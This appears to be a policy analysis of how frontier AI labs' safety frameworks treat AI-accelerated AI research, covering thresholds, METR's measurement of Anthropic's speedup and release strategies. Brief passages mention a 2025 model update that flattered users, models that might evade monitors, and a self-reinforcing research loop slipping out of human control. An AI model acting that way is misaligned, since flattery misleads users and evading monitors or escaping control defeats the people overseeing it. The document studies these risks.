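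At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This applies whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI says that models it forecasts will reach Critical also need extra safeguards during development. But OpenAI itself sets the standard for resuming development. Its Safety Advisory Group, composed of company leaders from several departments, assesses the model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee.

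### OpenAI's levels in use

OpenAI uses a set of tests to judge whether a model has reached High capability. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test uses 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In others, the model has to write efficient code for OpenAI's own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, or improve an existing model within five hours. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 78 per cent on the bug test, which OpenAI said was below the score it takes as a sign of High capability.

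Five days later, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. Taken literally, that is more labour than one assistant per researcher would supply. The two statements could both be true if the agents' work was worth less than a good engineer's. Still, the definition of High concerns the model's effect on the whole company, and a debugging test measures only a small part of that.

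In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model it had deployed externally at that level. It rated the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) dates the launch to 17 November, the day OpenAI published the system card, so the public learned of the rating only once the model was available. OpenAI did more than its framework lists for this level by also strengthening its monitoring and its protection against misaligned behaviour. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that these steps would be enough when it mattered most.

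OpenAI has not yet had to halt anything because of self-improvement. The nearest precedent is in cybersecurity, where its framework has the same clause. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some training and testing of Astra already met the company's new security rules, while many other jobs stayed paused until they met them too. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the determination. If it interpreted the clause the same way for self-improvement, a halt might mean a few weeks of partial delay while it upgraded its security.

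A revision of the framework is due. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but it appears not to have done so before Astra reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would extend the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The revision will have to deal with the awkward fact that OpenAI is trying to build something very like what the Critical level for self-improvement describes. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals, together with finding ways for people to remain involved.

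Much therefore depends on the people who apply the framework, and outsiders have had reason to question how OpenAI does so. GPT-5.6's High rating for cybersecurity meant that heavy internal use required misalignment safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put them in place. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

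### Google DeepMind's levels

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's replacement test requires the model to do more of the work, since it covers the whole research staff, but allows a higher cost.

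Before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For advanced machine-learning research, it extended this review to large-scale internal deployments. Anthropic, by contrast, may publish its analysis of an internal model weeks after it starts using the model. But Google DeepMind can recognise that a model has reached the acceleration level only after research has sped up, because the level depends on what developers have already done with the model.

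### Which duties limit the speed of research

| Threshold | What reaches it | Main duty | When the duty applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | A model that could replace all research staff at up to five times their cost, or progress doubled largely by automation | Better security, full logs, alignment tests and a public account of the risks | Analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
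| OpenAI: High | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Security controls | During development | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 speed for several months | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | During development, even without a planned release | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
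| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Progress substantially faster than in the past through use of the model | Safety case and security | Before public release and large-scale internal deployment | Google DeepMind's governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind: automation | A model that can do all the work of a Google AI research team | Safety case and stronger security | Before public release and large-scale internal deployment | Google DeepMind's governance bodies |

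Only OpenAI's halt acts directly on the speed of research, and once the company had safeguards it considered adequate, it could continue at five or ten times the old pace. The other duties in the table protect a fast research programme from theft, from misuse by users or staff, and from the models themselves. Security does restrain rivals, who could otherwise steal a model to speed up their own work, but it doesn't limit how fast the lab that built the model can go.

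Safeguards can still slow a lab down as a side effect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and says that its tighter security brought great cost and delays to frontier research. A safety case could cause a longer delay if a lab actually waited until it had a convincing one. The length of that delay would depend on how strict the reviewers, who work for the lab, were.

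A wide range of speedups also falls below the thresholds. If automation raised Anthropic's progress to 1.9 times the normal rate and held it there, the yearly gain in the company's own example would rise from ninefold to about 65-fold. Anthropic would still have to publish its regular Risk Reports, but it would not have reached the threshold for automated research.

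## Measuring how far AI speeds up a lab's own research

A lab that wants to know how close it is to one of these thresholds can survey its staff, test its models on research tasks or track its benchmark scores over time. It can then compare any speedup with the growth in its computing power and workforce to judge how much of the speedup came from AI. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's evidence too weak to support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, after a second review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the company's own threshold.

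### From productivity to progress

Researchers' output is easier to observe than the pace of progress, but output can grow much faster. If AI doubles the work each researcher gets done but not the computing power they need to test their ideas, the pace of progress less than doubles. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If C stays the same, doubling L multiplies the speed by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

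Better algorithms are also only part of progress, because labs train on more chips each year. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly progress, algorithms that improve 1.46 times as fast produce a fivefold gain instead of a threefold one. This raises total yearly progress to 15-fold, but doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain. AI therefore improves only 23 per cent faster, even though the researchers are doing twice as much.

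| Researchers' output | Speed of algorithmic progress | Total gain in a year | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 9-fold | Normal |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 15-fold | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 32-fold | 1.6 times |
| 7.4 times | 3 times | 81-fold | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | About 220-fold | 2.5 times |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, reaches a similar result with slightly different assumptions. Cotra estimates that researchers would need to get four to nine times as much done to double overall progress at first. Keeping up that pace would take more, about tenfold by Cotra's guess for late 2026, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner. All these numbers depend on how much labour matters compared with experiments, which nobody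 has measured well. If the exponent for labour were 0.8 instead of 0.55, a fourfold increase would be enough.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent.

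METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found other faults in the survey. Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but Anthropic had not questioned the other 11. The wording may also have influenced the staff, since Anthropic asked in the key table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

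Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously before then, for example by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the research direction. Anthropic's doubling test now covers this case.

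METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons outside the Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, word the questions neutrally and offer an answer such as "below 1 per cent". It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might give earlier warning than staff opinion.

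Employees surveyed about how much faster they work with AI have reported increasingly large speedups. A post quoted in *wunan's Shortform* gives a median of twofold and a mean above threefold for heavy users at Anthropic. The figure for Mythos Preview was fourfold, and Cotra reports informal estimates of about twelvefold from staff using internal models in late 2026. It is unclear what these figures mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly interprets a fourfold speedup as AI helping as much as if every employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into one. It considers a speedup that large very unlikely. Employees may instead be counting only the tasks that AI does well, some of which nobody would have bothered with before.

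Experiments can test such impressions, but they have become harder to run. In METR's first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower, and participants tended to overestimate how much AI helped them. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 but later decided that the results were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the results would understate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. In addition, participants running several AI agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took.

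Counting code avoids relying on anyone's impressions, but it is a poor measure of the code's value. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the rise still implies that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. Based on the table above, that would make overall progress about a fifth faster.

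### Testing models on research tasks

A lab can also give each new model the same research task and compare the results. Anthropic, for example, asks its models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement on one narrow task, but it does not make research 52 times faster, because researchers spend most of their time on other work. Test results may also overstate how useful a model's work is. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

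Tests also stop being informative once models do too well on them. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had become less confident in its assessment of automated research because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). METR had the same problem with its time horizon, which measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that the method needs some tasks that are too hard for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed.

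METR added much longer tasks in an update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so METR would need tasks that take a skilled person ten weeks to test the models of late 2027. Paying people to complete enough of these tasks would be slow and expensive.

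Some research questions, such as what to study next, also have no answer that a computer can check. METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data. These results are evidence against full automation of research in the near future, but weaker evidence against a doubling of the pace of progress, since people could keep making the judgements while AI did nearly everything else.

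### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of a lab's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training metrics, computing power, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

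The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up with rivals, which would make its progress look faster without moving the frontier as much.

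The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models during this period, and a larger model can produce a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that one such jump, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone fit a jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Anyone relying on public data could therefore have missed the acceleration.

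METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear standard of success. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its staff did not all agree. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR also said that models were reaching the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, and that its estimate could be too high if the earlier period had been unusually slow. The published measurement is therefore weaker than "twice as fast" suggests, and METR's confidence came largely from evidence that readers cannot see.

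METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict checked that member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety research.

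### How much of the speedup comes from AI

Benchmark scores can start rising faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models improved about two to three times as fast as others. A new training method invented entirely by people could have caused the same acceleration.

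METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80 per cent. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but it was confident that the computing power used to train models had not grown fast enough to explain the change. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or chips. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

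Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50 per cent. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but a lab also needs computing power for experiments. If AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, the lab has a strong reason to buy enough chips to test them. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and experiments doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. Doubling labour alone would raise it by 46 per cent, less than half of that gain.

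The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's effect. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, one could credit AI with the whole speedup. But a regulator who wanted to slow research down would care that the speedup depended on the chips. Tadepalli takes this as an argument for limiting the computing power that labs use for research.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

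METR's estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The confidence interval spans 1.5 to 2.8, well to either side of two, and the doubling test concerns overall capabilities, not just well-specified tasks. Anthropic also compares today's pace with the fastest it sustained without much help from AI, while METR used the average over 19 months. If the fastest pace had been 20 per cent above that average, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, a proper baseline might be lower and the ratio higher.

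Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. This would probably meet the requirement, since Anthropic doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling. Tadepalli's lower figure for AI's share makes it more doubtful that the requirement is met. The trend must also be likely to accelerate progress further, and the lack of bottlenecks suggests that it is.

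Anthropic's public statements have moved closer to claiming a twofold speedup. Its August Risk Report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

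In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also looked back at the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's "early warning threshold". METR published this judgement 113 days after 15 July. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of normal progress in that time.

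In early November Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had seen only METR's published report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it, though the company does not appear to have said so.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable estimate of how much faster its models are improving. It has said that agents did three days of work for every day its researchers did, but that figure describes labour rather than progress. If an agent's day of work was worth as much as a researcher's, the total would be four times the human work alone. Under the table's assumptions, progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast, or less if the agents' work was worth less.

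If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast for OpenAI to reach the fivefold speed of its Critical level. In Greenblatt's model, that takes about 54 times the labour. More computing power for experiments would reduce the labour needed, so counting the agents' working days cannot show how near OpenAI is to that level.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published an estimate either, although it would need one to tell when a model had reached its acceleration level.

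## Choosing the form and timing of a public release

Once a lab has estimated how much a model could speed up research, both at rival companies and internally, it must decide who outside the lab can use the model and when. It can give a few partners access months before anyone else, release the model to all customers at once, or publish the weights and give up control. Wider access brings more benefit and revenue, but makes the decision harder to undo if something goes wrong.

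### From no release to open weights

| Form of release | Direct harm | Acceleration | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Outsiders can misuse the model only if they steal it, but defenders get no help from it | Rivals get no outputs; the lab can still use the model for its own research | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Selected partners | Misuse is unlikely and easy to trace; defenders get a head start | Rivals may learn what is possible, but few can collect outputs | Mostly: the lab can end access, but rivals keep what they have learned |
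| Vetted users | More people can help or do harm, and some applicants may lie about their purpose | More revenue, and some risk of distillation through misused accounts | Mostly, as with partners |
| General access through the lab's servers | Anyone can attempt misuse, but the lab can filter requests and ban users | Much more revenue, distillation and pressure on rivals | Partly: the lab can withdraw the model, but not the outputs people have collected |
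| Open weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the lab can't see how people use the model | Other developers can study the model itself and build on it | No |

A lab can restrict who uses a model, what the model will do, or both, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Strict filters can cost a lab customers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's remark that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to sell their own models. Amodei also said Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can catch such attempts, but it can't count the ones it misses.

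A lab that runs a model on its own servers can also switch it off, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the company had pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. By 16 June, a week after Fable 5's launch, Stan (2026) was describing a shutdown by the White House in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*. But withdrawing a model doesn't recover its outputs, and US agencies say Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive over time. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that many of Anthropic's customers are businesses that have built its tools deep into their own software.

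### The case for early, gradual release

OpenAI has long argued for releasing models early and often. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. Releasing weaker systems first would also let OpenAI learn from recoverable mistakes, instead of having to get a very powerful system right on the first attempt. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI expects AI to improve through a series of systems rather than in one leap, so experience with each system helps make the next one safe.

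Frequent releases also prevent a large gap between what labs have and what the public knows about. If a lab releases a model every three months, people have to adjust to three months of progress at a time, rather than two years of progress at once when a lab releases its best model after holding everything back. The gap grows faster as research speeds up. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, six months of secrecy hides as much progress as a year used to.

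There is good evidence that real use reveals faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in the company's standard tests. Complaints came after the launch, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, so a limited release had not revealed the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. If OpenAI had given their doubts more weight, it could have avoided releasing the faulty update to the public.

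Society may not adapt between releases. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November, too quickly for a hospital or a legislature to keep up. Gradual release gives institutions time to adapt only if the lab leaves enough time between major advances.

### The case against

Each release can push other developers to move faster, as ChatGPT's did in 2022. In a 2023 essay, Altman listed an accelerating, unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment, and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms came to outweigh the benefits. He did not explain how OpenAI would recognise when this had happened.

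Competition has since intensified. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 20 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during a price war. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody can train and test a frontier model in eight days, so OpenAI must already have been preparing it, and Anthropic's launch can have changed the date only slightly. Competitive pressure probably has more effect over several releases, as each company plans its next model expecting the others to have something better soon. Lower prices also give more developers access to a strong coding assistant they could not otherwise afford.

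*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's racing at the frontier induces others to race. Anthropic's example may also improve their safety practices, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own practices "woefully inadequate", which makes this a poor trade-off. Amodei's evidence for the benefit comes largely from recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that this still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a lab could release its models somewhat later than its rivals and keep part of its influence.

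Another objection is that lessons from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. If a model is too weak to evade its monitors, its good behaviour is little evidence of what a model that could evade them would do. Abilities can also improve abruptly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a hardened simulation of a company network that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. Anyone who had planned defences around GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities would have been badly unprepared for its successors.

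Anthropic's recent experience supports both sides. In November it said its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, so safeguards it had accepted for one generation were not good enough for the next. But Anthropic discovered this before a general release, and years of running classifiers on public models must have taught it something about how they fail. Methods for finding weaknesses may still work on stronger models that need better safeguards.

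### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early attempt at a gradual release involved open weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth the size. It worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and write spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

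OpenAI used the nine months for research with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version scored 6.72, so by this measure, releasing the full model added little danger. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) also describes work on detecting GPT-2's output and on possible misuse. OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

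That result is hard to interpret. The original fears may have been exaggerated, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights on their own computers. The staged release could not stop others from replicating the model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and later that month two computer scientists from Brown University published their own full-size version. Widespread news that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to publish probably encouraged some of these efforts.

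OpenAI later described its treatment of GPT-2 as the kind of caution that makes sense if very powerful AI arrives suddenly, and contrasted it with iterative deployment. Its method of releasing GPT-2 in stages is also outdated. Each stage put another set of weights on the internet, so OpenAI could not reverse it. Labs that keep their models on their own servers can now gradually widen access to a single model or loosen its filters, and reverse either change if necessary.

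### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners, and to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Google is one of Anthropic's main competitors in AI, so a restricted release can still give a rival access to the model.

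Anthropic first had models of this class in February, according to Constantin. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei said the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". His estimate is therefore plausible, since a four-month delay can use up most of such a lead.

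The restriction seems to have given defenders a head start. In early October, about six months after the partners got access, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic had given nobody access until June, defenders would have had about four months. The benefit still depended on how many flaws the partners and other software makers could fix in the months after April, when Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found were unpatched.

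The effect on acceleration is harder to judge. Because few people could use the model, rivals had little chance to copy its outputs. But every developer learned from the announcement that an AI model could find such flaws, and roughly how good the best one was. By August OpenAI had a model that it thought might have reached the highest level it defines for hacking ability. OpenAI may well have been heading there already, so its progress doesn't show that the announcement sped it up. Still, keeping the model from the public delayed a capable competitor by a few months at most.

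### OpenAI's Critical-rated models

OpenAI's framework sets the Critical level for cybersecurity very high. A model can reach it by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and developing working attacks on them without human help. It can also reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI has since released two models that it treats as Critical, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after determining that the model might have reached the level.

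OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model is rated Critical, but the halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A Critical rating can therefore delay a launch without preventing it. If the model is launched, public safety depends on how well the safeguards work.

The UK AI Security Institute tested both models with the safeguards off, and its results suggest how much the safeguards have to prevent. The institute said the results supported the Critical rating. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into the network was $168, which almost any criminal could afford. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one.

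OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic had with Mythos, but the two periods are not directly comparable. Anthropic's four months began when it first had the models, while OpenAI's 27 days began with a formal determination. Astra also added less to the existing danger than it would have in February, because Anthropic had already launched Mythos-class models in June. By the same reasoning, each later lab could wait a little less than the one before.

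Safeguards against hacking do little to keep a release from speeding up dangerous AI research. Engineers at other AI companies can still use most of the abilities that led to GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement, unless OpenAI identifies those engineers and blocks their access.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters or bans, so it has to make the model itself safer. The Chinese lab Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, still well above the previous model's 33 per cent.

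Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over the previous one. Most of its hacking ability apparently came from elsewhere, probably from general programming skill, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it wanted people to use for coding. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

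Moonshot launched the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. In the 12 days between, it could see how people used the model on its own servers, but it had little time to act on what it saw. Once the weights were public, it could no longer withdraw the model, and other developers could build on it freely.

### What Anthropic had paused by 30 November 2026

On 30 November Amodei disclosed in a single essay that Anthropic had held back its models at three different points.

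| What Anthropic held back | Until when |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve; no date given |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Pre-training of its next model | From November to January at the earliest |

Only the first of these is a pause in public releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches. He did not name the models or say how many.

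Claude Fable 5.2 was not among them. Anthropic had launched it on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, and it remained available along with Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, as Rojas reports. The word "recently" doesn't establish whether Anthropic decided on the pause before or after that launch. If it decided before, it must have considered Fable 5.2's safeguards sufficient; otherwise, it may have learned something new in November after the release.

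Much of the confusion between delaying training and delaying a release came from the press. Despite its headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay in training. Johnson applied the six weeks to the release of Anthropic's latest model, although they refer to the pre-training of a model that does not yet exist. Other reports were more accurate. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) correctly describes a training delay, and *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) lists that delay separately from the postponed launches.

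The mistake matters because the two pauses could end at very different times. Anthropic could improve its classifiers and release a finished model before January, or it could start the new training run on schedule while the releases stayed on hold. The wording also covers only general release, so Anthropic could still offer the paused models to selected partners, as it had with Mythos Preview. It could also use them for its own research, subject to any limits on the one model whose internal deployment it had delayed.

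## Limiting how a lab uses its own unreleased models

When a lab keeps a model from the public, its researchers may still use it every day. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it did not plan to release a model it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. It said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Withholding Model 2 kept rivals from copying its outputs, but Anthropic could still use it to help build the next model.

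### A loop that needs no customers

Stix and colleagues describe this kind of use as a self-reinforcing loop, in which a lab gives each new model a larger share of the research. After several rounds, people may no longer understand or control what the models are building. This can happen even if the lab never releases the models to customers. Withholding a model costs the lab revenue but frees the chips that customers would have used, and the lab can run research agents on them instead.

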